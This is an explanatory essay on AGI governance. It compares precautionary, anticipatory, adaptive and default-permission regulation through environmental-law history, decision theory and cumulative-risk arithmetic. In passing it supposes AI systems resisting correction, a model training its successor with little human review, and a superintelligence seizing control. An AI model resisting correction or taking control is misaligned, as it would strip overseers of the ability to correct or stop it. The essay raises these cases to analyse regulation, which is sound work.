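# Precautionary approaches to AGI governance, compared with anticipatory and adaptive regulation

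## What precautionary, anticipatory and adaptive regulation mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, so well-informed people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The term describes only ability, not what such a system would do or whether people could control it.

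Governments have to choose a policy on AGI before anyone can establish how dangerous it is. They have roughly four options. A precautionary approach restricts development until developers show that it is safe to continue. Anticipatory regulation prepares rules and institutions for abilities that AI systems do not have yet. Adaptive regulation starts with provisional rules and revises them as evidence comes in. The fourth option is to permit development by default and act when somebody demonstrates harm. None of these ideas began with AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from environmental and health law, where people have argued about air pollution, pesticides and beef for half a century.

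### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, as *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* recounts. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, illustrate the difference with lightning and mobile phones. Both may carry a low probability of death, but lightning deaths are familiar and countable, whereas scientists at the time were unsure whether phone radiation caused brain tumours. A low probability and an unknown probability can call for different handling even when the best estimate is the same.

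Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, people can name the possible outcomes but cannot give them reliable probabilities. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* explains that the policy scholar Andrew Stirling sorts such situations by how much people know about what could happen and how likely it is, and warns that learning more sometimes undermines what people thought they knew. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a guide written for the European Parliament, reserves the word "prevention" for dangers with known effects and known probabilities. It suggests reducing exposure to the hazard when the probabilities are unknown, and limiting the damage that a surprise can do when the effects are unknown too.

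AGI involves all of these at once, and arguments about it often shift between them. Wrong medical answers from a current model are a risk, because testers can count how often they occur. Whether a far more capable system would resist correction is a matter of deep uncertainty, because the outcome can be described but there is no record of how often it happens. There are presumably also effects that nobody has thought of. Decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities, and the best known is maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. But these rules still require a list of possible outcomes.

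### From the Vorsorgeprinzip to the European Commission

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that justify protective action against a credible threat of serious harm before scientists have established the harm. Its English name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which Bourguignon notes could equally be translated as "foresight principle". Accounts of its origin differ. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994) traces it to German social and legal thought of the 1930s and a notion of good household management, in which individuals, business and the state manage change together. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle* traces it to German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s and dates its first appearance in English to 1982. Sweden's 1969 Environmental Protection Act is another early example. According to the OECD's *Understanding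 and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the Act let authorities require protective measures or even ban an activity if the risk was not too remote, without having to demonstrate that the activity would do damage.

*Precautionary principle* (2021), an explanation by Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, shows what the German version added to ordinary safety law. Older law already required the state to prevent dangers, meaning damage that officials could foresee with reasonable probability. *Vorsorge* (precaution) lets the state act earlier, on plausible or serious indications of a risk. Whoever is causing the suspected risk may then have to rebut those indications. The principle does not settle what the state should do next, and the agency describes options from gathering information to prohibiting an activity.

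International agreements adopted the idea in the 1980s, and its wording soon changed. Bourguignon compares two declarations on North Sea pollution. In 1987, ministers accepted that they might need to control the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. In 1990, they promised to act on persistent, toxic substances even where there was "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Both declarations use the word "precautionary", so few people outside the field would notice how much weaker the evidence requirement had become.

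The best-known formulation of the precautionary approach is milder than either. It is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at the Earth Summit. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. These conditions leave governments other grounds for inaction, as does the provision that states apply the approach "according to their capabilities". A government that did nothing because every available measure cost too much could plausibly claim to have complied.

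In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and wrote a much more demanding version of the principle than Rio's. The text is in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting. When an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, the participants wrote, precautionary measures *should* be taken, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They dropped Rio's "serious or irreversible" and its condition about cost. They also placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, "rather than the public", and asked decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

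The European Union had meanwhile written the principle into its treaty without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sought to provide guidelines, partly to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. Under these guidelines, officials first identify a potentially harmful effect, then evaluate the science as completely as they can. They may invoke the principle only if the risk is still too uncertain to determine. The next step is to decide what level of risk society will accept, which the Commission calls an "eminently political" choice, and doing nothing can be a legitimate answer.

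If officials act, the measure must meet six conditions. It must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat comparable cases alike, and be consistent with measures already taken in similar fields. It must also be based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, remain open to review, and be capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The Commission rejected the pursuit of zero risk. It said that a total ban will sometimes be disproportionate and sometimes be the only possible response.

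All of these texts concern the environment and health, so applying the principle to AGI extends it by analogy. The OECD notes that people contest its use outside environmental policy, even in areas more familiar than AGI.

### Three versions of the principle, and the parts of any version

Wiener and Rogers mention a catalogue of 19 interpretations of the precautionary principle and then reduce them to three. Bourguignon uses the same three and calls them minimal, median and maximal.

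The minimal version, of which Principle 15 is the standard example, holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. It *permits* a government to regulate on incomplete evidence. Wiener and Rogers think this is true but limited, because evidence is always incomplete, so the principle rebuts a bad argument against regulating without settling what to do.

The median version holds that uncertainty justifies action and that governments should act. The main sentence of the Wingspread statement is an example. But a government that does not know what causes a harm may not know which measures would prevent it.

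The maximal version forbids the activity until its proponent demonstrates safety, as the Wingspread sentence about the burden of proof suggests. A good practical argument for this version is that the company behind a product can usually find out about its dangers more cheaply than anyone else. Wiener and Rogers worry about what counts as a demonstration. A rule that requires proponents to show *acceptable* risk resembles the licensing of medicines, but nobody could satisfy a rule that requires them to show *no* risk, and a critic could use the same standard to demand that the rule's supporters prove the regulation harmless. Writers often call the minimal version "weak" and the more demanding ones "strong", which is convenient but hides the difference between requiring acceptable risk and requiring none.

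The European Commission's position fits the scheme only in part. Wiener and Rogers say that it starts from the minimal version and adds qualifications, which is right for most products. But the Commission also describes, with approval, laws that treat medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until a business does the scientific work to show otherwise. For other products it would consider reversing the burden of proof case by case, and it insists that such a reversal "cannot be made a general rule". European policy therefore already has two defaults, one for ordinary products and one for products that legislators regard as dangerous from the start. A good part of the dispute about AGI is over which class the most capable AI models belong in.

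It helps to examine four parts of any proposed version separately: the harm, the evidence that triggers action, the response, and the proof.

The threshold for harm ranges from "harm" in the Wingspread Statement to "serious or irreversible damage" in the Rio Declaration. In 2005, a UNESCO commission proposed "morally unacceptable harm", which Bourguignon reports as harm that threatens human life or health, is effectively irreversible, is unfair to future generations, or is imposed without regard for the human rights of those affected. Most catastrophic AI scenarios would meet any of these thresholds, so the harm threshold is probably the least contentious part for AGI.

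The amount of evidence needed to trigger the principle is harder to define. Bourguignon places the formulations on a scale of evidence, with the Rio Declaration towards the demanding end, the Swedish environmental code and the French environmental charter around the middle, and the 1990 North Sea declaration well below them. The Commission allowed officials to act on a minority scientific view if its holders were credible. But the OECD stresses that the principle is not meant for hypothetical effects or imaginary risks, and it reports critics' complaint that the Commission never specified the minimum evidence needed to invoke it. People who disagree about whether AI catastrophe is speculative or plausible are, in these terms, arguing about the trigger, for which the existing texts do not give a number.

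Choosing a precautionary response is separate from judging the threat and the evidence. The response could be to fund research, warn the public, tighten controls or ban a product. Someone can believe that the threat from AGI is grave and the evidence sufficient, and still think that a ban is the wrong tool.

Finally, the burden of proof differs from the standard of proof. The party with the burden must show that a claim is true or lose the decision. The standard is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. The standard can matter more, though public argument tends to focus on the burden. For example, a developer that must prove safety, but can do so by passing one easy test, is regulated more lightly than a developer whose regulator must justify intervening but needs only a reasonable suspicion.

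### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Anticipatory and adaptive regulation are both responses to the fact that the law usually lags behind new technology. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) calls this a classic pattern, and writers on regulation call it the pacing problem. Cryptocurrency is a recent example. According to Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, authorities before 2017 regarded the underlying technology as too immature to think about regulating in financial markets. Then companies began selling digital coins to the public in large numbers. The European Union adopted its rules in 2023 and was the first major jurisdiction to do so.

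The second problem is named after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. A technology is easiest to change early on, when regulators know too little about its effects to regulate it well. By the time they understand the effects, firms have invested, users depend on the product, and change has become slow and expensive. Ahern gives the example of the big online platforms, which governments left alone until controlling them had become very difficult.

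The two problems are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because a legislature that acts sooner also acts on less information. One response to the dilemma is to use foresight to get some of the information early. Another is to keep change easy, so that a late correction is still possible. A third is to hold the technology back while knowledge of its effects catches up, which is what strong precaution amounts to.

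Anticipatory regulation uses foresight to prepare institutions and rules for developments that have not happened yet. Ahern quotes an OECD definition that refers to the "systematic embedding and application of strategic foresight" throughout government. Officials work through several plausible futures and ask what they would need in each. Ahern divides the approach into foresight, experimentation (trial rules, or supervised testing environments known as regulatory sandboxes) and learning from the results. It often leads to measures short of a rule, such as hiring people who understand the technology or funding research on it. The approach is not inherently restrictive. Ahern recommends it largely as a way to help new markets grow, though an advocate of AI safety might use the same methods to draft a halt order in advance. Ahern lists Australia, Canada, Estonia, Finland and Singapore among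 the pioneers.

Adaptive regulation is designed from the start to be monitored, reviewed and changed as evidence comes in. The first rule is provisional, and the law provides for revising it, for instance through periodic review. The 2026 paper on adaptive regulation recommends this as the default for emerging technologies because information about them is scarce at first and they keep changing. It also identifies two cases that need additional measures: technologies that carry a small chance of an extreme outcome, and firms that may react to a rule by finding a way around it. For extreme outcomes, the paper recommends specifying them beforehand and using scenarios to plan for them. This concession that adaptive regulation needs a supplement is significant for AGI, because regulators cannot rely on learning from experience if the first bad experience is a catastrophe.

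### The approaches compared

Products permitted by default are still subject to law. Courts can award damages to people whom a product injures, and regulators can step in, but regulators have to make the case first. For example, according to Wiener and Rogers, the US Supreme Court held in a 1980 decision on benzene, a toxic industrial chemical, that the federal workplace safety agency could not regulate on conjecture and had to demonstrate a "significant risk" beforehand.

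Every default reflects a judgement about two kinds of mistake. Regulators make a false negative when they clear something that turns out to be harmful, and a false positive when they restrict something that turns out to be safe. With a false positive, people lose money, freedom and the technology's benefits, which can include better health. Wiener and Rogers compare the choice to a criminal trial, where "innocent until proven guilty" risks false negatives and "guilty until proven innocent" risks false positives. The table is simplified, and its first row describes the strongest version of precaution.

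| Approach | What is allowed before the evidence is in | Who must show what | What changes the rule | Error its supporters most fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | Little beyond research and supervised tests | The developer must show acceptable safety | Evidence that the risk is acceptable | A false negative, above all an irreversible one |
| Anticipatory | Whatever falls short of conditions that regulators set in advance | Regulators must identify the abilities that matter; developers must show that they meet the conditions | New forecasts, or the arrival of the ability | Having no rule ready when the ability arrives |
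| Adaptive | Development within provisional limits | Developers must report what happens; regulators must justify keeping or changing the limits | Reviews and new data | A mistaken rule that stays in force |
| Default permission | Anything that existing law does not forbid | Regulators or injured people must show harm or significant risk | Proof of harm or significant risk | A false positive that blocks something useful |

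### Why the categories overlap

Real policies rarely fit just one of these categories. The clearest example is the European Commission's guidelines, which are both precautionary and adaptive. Under the Communication, precautionary measures are provisional, research must continue while they are in force, and officials must re-examine them in light of the findings. European food law combines the two approaches in the same way. Article 7 of the 2002 regulation, reproduced in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, allows "provisional risk management measures" while scientists gather the information they need for a fuller assessment.

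The other approaches overlap too. *Vorsorge* means something close to foresight, so anticipation was part of precaution from the beginning. Ahern's version of anticipatory governance includes learning and experimentation, so parts of it are hard to distinguish from adaptive regulation. Bourguignon describes a "procedural" reading of the precautionary principle that an adaptive regulator could accept without changing much. Under this reading, decisions are iterative, the regulator and the proponent share the burden of proof, and no particular measure follows automatically.

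The approaches overlap, but they still differ in what happens when the evidence stays inconclusive. Under the Commission's approach, a precautionary measure has no fixed expiry date and stays in place as long as the scientific data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. Under default permission, the developer may continue while the data are inconclusive. Adaptive regulation can go either way, depending on whether the first provisional rule was a permission or a restriction, and on what happens if a review ends without an answer. For AGI, this difference could matter more than any other, because the research may stay inconclusive until the system exists.

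The labels are also better applied to particular rules than to whole governments. Wiener and Rogers found Europe stricter about hormones in beef and the United States stricter about mad cow disease in donated blood, and concluded that neither was more precautionary overall. In their account, a rule is more precautionary the earlier it takes effect and the more tightly it restricts the suspected source of harm.

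### A case: a model that trains its successor

Suppose a developer wants to let one of its AI models run the training of the next one. The model would choose the data, write and launch the training code, grade the results and decide what to change. Engineers would read a weekly summary and approve the final release, but review very little else. The developer has tested the current model and found nothing alarming. It expects to save months of work, and it believes a competitor is about to do the same.

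A flaw in the first model's aims or judgement could pass unnoticed into the successor, which might then train another. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. After a few rounds, people might be unable to check the work. The developer has had no accident of this kind. Its tests give information about the current model, but it is deeply uncertain how well they predict the behaviour of a more capable successor.

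A regulator applying strong precaution would tell the developer to wait until it can show that the arrangement is acceptably safe, and would have to decide what evidence is enough to show that. An anticipatory regulator would ideally have foreseen the request and already have rules on how much human review such a run requires. An adaptive regulator might allow a limited run, with full logs and a right to stop it, and set new terms after seeing the results. Under default permission, the developer could start tomorrow, and anyone who wanted to stop it would first have to produce evidence of harm or significant risk.

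## The case for precaution when probabilities are unknown

Neither the developer in that example nor its regulator has a reliable estimate of the chance that the successor model will resist correction. Default permission lets the developer proceed anyway. Supporters of precaution argue that going ahead is reckless when the worst outcome is a catastrophe and nobody can say how likely it is. Philosophers have defended this view in several ways, and some of their arguments justify only measures much weaker than a halt.

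### Maximin and the conditions for using it

When people know the probabilities, the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Nobody can calculate this sum without probabilities, but maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, requires only a ranking of the outcomes.

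As a general rule, maximin is far too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with an option worth either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin picks the first, and so passes up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. A society that followed the rule everywhere would also spend heavily on every conceivable catastrophe, and might have no money left for dangers that are less severe but quite likely.

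The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, accepted that it suits only special circumstances, marked by three conditions: probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable, the chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept. He thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three hold to the highest degree.

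In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. He imagines a choice between two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or are shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 matters so little next to being shot. The example depends on not knowing the odds, since you might reasonably take the first option if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million.

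Gardiner added a requirement that the outcomes be realistic, because otherwise anyone could block any activity by inventing a disaster. Other philosophers set similar conditions, and Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls his an "anti-paranoia requirement".

AGI seems to meet Rawls's first and third conditions, since the chance of losing control of it is deeply uncertain and human extinction is an outcome one can hardly accept. But few people are completely ignorant about the odds. Someone who cannot choose between 1% and 20% may still be confident that the chance is not one in a trillion, and a range like that is enough for a rough calculation. The second condition is more doubtful, because many people care a great deal about the benefits AGI could bring.

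### How unlikely a catastrophe must be before people can ignore it

Gardiner's requirement leaves open how credible a threat has to be. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that this depends on the size of the harm. The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already treat many patients who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack cases, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Price, a philosopher, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

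Price suggests the accident rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. By that standard, dismissing the concern is very hard to justify. Suppose a sceptic gives the worried scientists only a 1% chance of being broadly right, and puts the chance of extinction at only 1% if they are. The risk is then 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times Price's limit.

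However, Price's argument is mainly about which risks deserve serious attention. A government could accept all of it and respond by funding research. People also disagree widely about the acceptable level of risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in order to continue AI development. Aaronson, who like Price takes the danger seriously, put his own at 2%, which is 200,000 times Price's figure.

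Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make a stronger claim about a narrower class of risks. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is fine for local harm, and precaution should be decisive only where there is a risk of "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as extinction.

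Taleb and colleagues argue that small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated. A gambler who stakes everything at a one-in-ten-thousand risk of losing will very probably survive the first bet. After 10,000 such bets, the chance of having lost everything is about 63%, and it approaches certainty with further bets. A policy of accepting each risk of ruin because it is small will therefore eventually end in ruin. They add that a good record so far does not show that the policy is safe, because evidence of ruin comes too late to use.

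The mathematics is right if the risk per bet stays about the same, but the risk can fall. If the first bet carries a 1% risk and each later bet carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never reaches 2%, however long the gambler plays. So the argument applies to AI only if developers fail to make each generation safer fast enough. That could easily happen, but whether it does depends on engineering and doesn't follow from probability theory.

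Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is permanent and therefore an infinite loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh at any probability above zero. But this reasoning makes a risk of one in a trillion as intolerable as a risk of one in ten. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that some risks are practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, but AGI has no such record. If delaying AGI also leaves humanity exposed to some other route to extinction, however, there are infinite losses on both sides, and comparing them cannot show which option is better.

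Much also depends on which risks count as systemic. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe restrictions on genetically modified crops but thought the dangers of nuclear energy were comparatively limited. Many people would have considered nuclear energy the systemic risk and the dangers of the crops limited.

### How much of the risk a delay would remove

One can argue for caution without relying on maximin or infinite losses. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik objects to rules that place a heavy burden of proof on one side and prefers to weigh expected values symmetrically. He still concludes that novel and transformative technologies justify a high degree of caution.

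A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that delaying a project costs D, which includes the benefits that people go without in the meantime. If the project goes ahead at once, there is a probability p of a catastrophe of size L, so the expected loss is p × L. A delay removes a fraction r of that probability. With the delay, the expected loss is D + p × (1 − r) × L. Comparing the two, delay pays when

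p × r × L > D

Now suppose that the catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as the delay, so that L = 10,000 D.

| Fraction of the risk that delay removes (r) | Delay pays if p exceeds | Expected loss avoided if p is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 D |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 D |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 D |

Two people can agree that the probability of catastrophe, p, is 0.5% and still disagree about a delay, because one thinks the fraction of the risk it would remove, r, is a tenth and the other thinks it is a hundredth. Much of the public argument is about p, but r matters just as much in the formula. It will be low if other developers continue their work during the delay, or if safety researchers learn little from it. If the delay lets a less careful developer take the lead, r could be negative.

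The ratio of 10,000 is an illustration. If D is ten times larger relative to L, every threshold in the table rises tenfold. People who expect AGI to cure major diseases will put D high, and people who count the loss of all future generations will put L higher still. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He is reluctant to base a prohibition on that figure alone, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses. He doesn't need the figure for his own case, though, because he judges the present risk to be in double-digit percentages.

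The maximin argument also depends on r, though less visibly. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, lists among Gardiner's conditions that the precaution is sure to avert the catastrophe (r = 1 in this notation). If a halt would only make catastrophe less likely, its worst outcome is a catastrophe plus whatever is lost by halting. That is slightly worse than the worst outcome of carrying on, so strict maximin favours carrying on.

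The same thing happens in an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, but it will do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome of treatment is −17 and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12. Hansson concludes that the precautionary choice is to leave the lake alone. But a rival cautious rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Treatment could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by at most 7, so this rule favours treatment.

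A supporter of halting AGI development who relies on maximin has to claim that the halt would prevent catastrophe. Otherwise they need a rule under which making catastrophe less likely counts as a benefit, and they again have to estimate p and r.

### Sunstein's objections and the replies

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) does not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, but he criticizes the strong version. He understands it as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, and argues that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

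Precautions carry risks too. Strict testing of medicines protects some patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from others. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Regulation also costs money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein reports estimates of one life lost for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost, though he acknowledges that researchers dispute them. He thinks the precautionary principle *seems* to give guidance because people focus on one danger at a time and feel losses more keenly than forgone gains.

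The objection extends easily to AGI. A halt could delay medical treatments, and some people would die waiting for them. It could also leave the world less prepared for a pandemic. A rule that prohibits any action with a plausible risk of serious harm would therefore prohibit both the developer's training run and the regulator's halt order.

Gardiner's version avoids paralysis because it applies only when the gains forgone are small, but Steel reports that critics such as Sunstein consider it trivial. They say that one should obviously take a precaution that is certain to prevent a catastrophe and sacrifices practically nothing. The hard cases are those where precaution means giving up a lot. Steel largely agrees, and adds that many decision rules give the same answer in Gardiner's easy case, so it helps little in choosing between them when its conditions fail. AGI looks like one of the hard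 cases, because if its benefits would be very large, Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little for gains does not hold.

One reply available to supporters of precaution is Jonathan Aldred's reading of the condition, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this reading, "caring little" means that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could compensate for them, so the condition can hold even when the gains are enormous. The argument then works, but only for people who already believe that nothing could compensate for a risk of extinction. Aaronson evidently does not believe this, given his 2% figure.

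I would not put much weight on that reply, and a better one concerns time.

A temporary halt would delay the benefits of AGI, whereas extinction would eliminate them permanently. Losing a few years of those benefits is a modest loss for many purposes, but not for people who die during those years. A permanent ban would give up all the benefits.

Steel also proposes a solution to the paralysis, after rejecting several popular replies. Ignoring risks that fall below a certain standard of evidence doesn't help, because the evidence for a precaution's side effects may also meet that standard. Nor does it help to say that only one danger is relevant in the context of each decision. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is guarding against infection, but it would be foolish to ignore resistant bacteria when deciding whether all surgeons should do the same.

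His own solution develops the familiar idea that a precaution should be proportionate. One requirement is consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. Anyone applying the principle must therefore state exactly what harm and how much evidence trigger it, and then apply the same test to the remedy.

For example, suppose a rule requires action against any scientifically plausible threat of serious harm. That rule would also prohibit a six-month halt to the largest training runs, because delaying medicines is a serious harm too. If the rule covers only plausible threats of human extinction, AGI arguably still triggers it and a six-month halt probably does not, so the rule recommends the halt without contradicting itself. A permanent worldwide ban is harder to defend under this narrower rule. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because he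 thinks that other things threaten humanity and that AI might save people from them. If that is plausible, a permanent ban is also a plausible threat of extinction, and the rule prohibits it. Steel's requirement answers Sunstein's objection in principle, but it favours limited precautions over sweeping ones.

### Whether precaution can be a consistent rule

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule, because precise versions of it contradict other common requirements of rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) restates Peterson's two results in a more general form.

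Some rules consider only the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose one project carries a 2% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a collapse that some people survive, while a second carries a 1% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of such a collapse. These rules treat the projects as equally acceptable because each has a 3% total chance of catastrophe, but anyone who thinks extinction is worse will prefer the second.

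Peterson's second result is that two beliefs about trade-offs contradict each other. One is that an option is unacceptable whenever it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe. The other is that at least one such option is acceptable anyway, perhaps because its benefits are so great. Defenders of precaution replied that Peterson had assumed that people can compare all the values and probabilities involved, which they cannot do under deep uncertainty. Stewart proves that the contradictions remain without that assumption. Still, "incoherent" is a strong word for Peterson's second result, which mostly shows that nobody can give catastrophe priority in every case and also make exceptions.

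Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in turn. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one credible probability estimate, then chooses the one whose worst expected value across those estimates is highest. In the model above, suppose r is 0.1 and credible estimates of p run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Carrying on is better at the low end and delay is better at the high end, so both survive the first step. At the high end, where both options do worst, the expected loss is 1,000 D from carrying on and 901 D from delay, so the decision-maker chooses delay.

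With only these two options, the procedure amounts to using the highest credible estimate of p, which is a reasonable way to express precaution. But if r is also uncertain, the procedure uses the lowest credible estimate of r, so, like maximin, it favors carrying on if a delay might achieve nothing.

In the "lexical" model proposed by the philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors, a decision-maker always chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that any such model has at least one of three defects.

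He illustrates them with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the physics laboratory CERN. In 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, but nobody could have been absolutely certain that the critics were wrong. The first defect is that the lexical model gives extreme importance to trivial differences. Under this model, even such a slight doubt outweighs any possible benefit, so CERN should have abandoned the experiment.

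One could repair the model by ignoring risks below a cut-off, and *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, an earlier paper by Stefánsson, argues that anyone who accepts some trade-offs needs such a provision. But if the cut-off is precise, a minute increase in risk that crosses it has the same extreme effect. A vague cut-off leads to the other defects, cyclical choices or paralysis. A government might repeatedly accept a little more risk for a little more money, with each step looking acceptable, until it reached an option that it would reject in favour of the one it started with. Otherwise, at some point neither of two available options would be permissible.

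Regulators can probably tolerate the first defect. A speed limit also gives great legal importance to a difference of one kilometre per hour, and nobody infers that the difference has great moral importance. Stefánsson accepts that the lexical model may work better in practice than expected-value calculations when decision-makers lack the necessary numbers. His argument is a stronger objection to the idea that avoiding catastrophe has absolute priority over everything else.

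### One release or the whole series

Cut-offs cause a more practical problem when risk arrives in small pieces. Thoma (2022) argues in *Time for caution* that the risks that matter most for precaution typically accumulate over time, so a precautionary principle works only if it constrains a whole sequence of decisions. Vredenburgh (2025) applies this to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Each new system may be only slightly more advanced than the last and add very little risk, even though the whole series adds a lot.

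Suppose a regulator intervenes only when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1%, and a developer proposes a release with a risk of 0.1%. The regulator allows it, and allows the next 99 releases for the same reason. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A regulator who had considered all 100 releases together would have intervened before the first. Häggström makes the same point about the Faust parameter. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next model and for competitors' models, and after 35 such releases, extinction is more likely than not.

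The precautionary principle does not specify whether to judge a single release or the whole series of releases, and these two approaches give opposite answers. Vredenburgh fears that politicians will look only at the single release, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

A regulator could instead set a total budget for risk. With a budget of 5%, the developer in the example could make 51 releases before having to stop. But the budget is hardest to defend when it runs out. The first 51 releases have gone well, their risk is in the past, and the next release is no more dangerous than they were, so the regulator may be tempted to start a new budget, and then another. Thoma warns that people who disregard past risks in this way will often fail to follow the principle, and that vague thresholds make procrastination even easier.

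The 9.5% figure also depends on the releases being independent. If the danger in all 100 comes from a single shared flaw, which either exists or does not, the total could be close to 0.1%. The risk per release may also grow as the systems become more capable, in which case 9.5% is too low. Expected-value reasoning handles the series better because it has no threshold below which small risks are ignored. If forgoing one release means a loss of D and a catastrophe means a loss of 10,000 D, then a 0.1% risk carries an expected loss of 10 D. That is ten times the loss from forgoing the release, so even the first release is not worth the risk.

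How the harm would come about matters too. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic upheaval, gradually weaken the systems that society relies on until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Vredenburgh compares the accumulative kind to a financial crisis, in which no single bank causes the crash and the system seems sound until it is already fragile.

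The problem of scope is most obvious for accumulative risk, because no single product does the damage. But it also affects decisive risk, since a developer may approach a dangerous system through many small improvements, each slightly raising the chance of disaster. The two risks differ more in their remedies, because stopping the most advanced training runs could remove a good part of the decisive risk if the halt held, but would do much less about accumulative risk from AI systems already in use throughout the economy. Vredenburgh recommends addressing that risk by monitoring the resilience of whole systems, much as central banks have tested whether banks could survive a sudden shock.

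## Making developers prove safety before they proceed

That kind of monitoring lets developers continue until somebody finds a problem. For decisive risks, supporters of precaution usually want a stricter rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

### What moving the burden involves

A law that shifts the burden of proof has to specify who must prove what, to what standard, before whom, and when. The burden usually falls on the developer, although a firm that builds a product on someone else's model may know little about how that model works. The claim to be proved could be that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, that it will not escape human control, or that its benefits outweigh its risks. The standard could be "reasonable assurance" or a numerical probability. The judge could be the company's own board, an auditor, a government agency or a court.

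The rule could apply before training, before internal use, or before release. This choice matters more for AI than for most products because a model can write code and run experiments inside a company long before release, while a medicine in a storeroom harms nobody. A rule that covered only releases would not stop the developer in the recurring example from letting its model train a successor.

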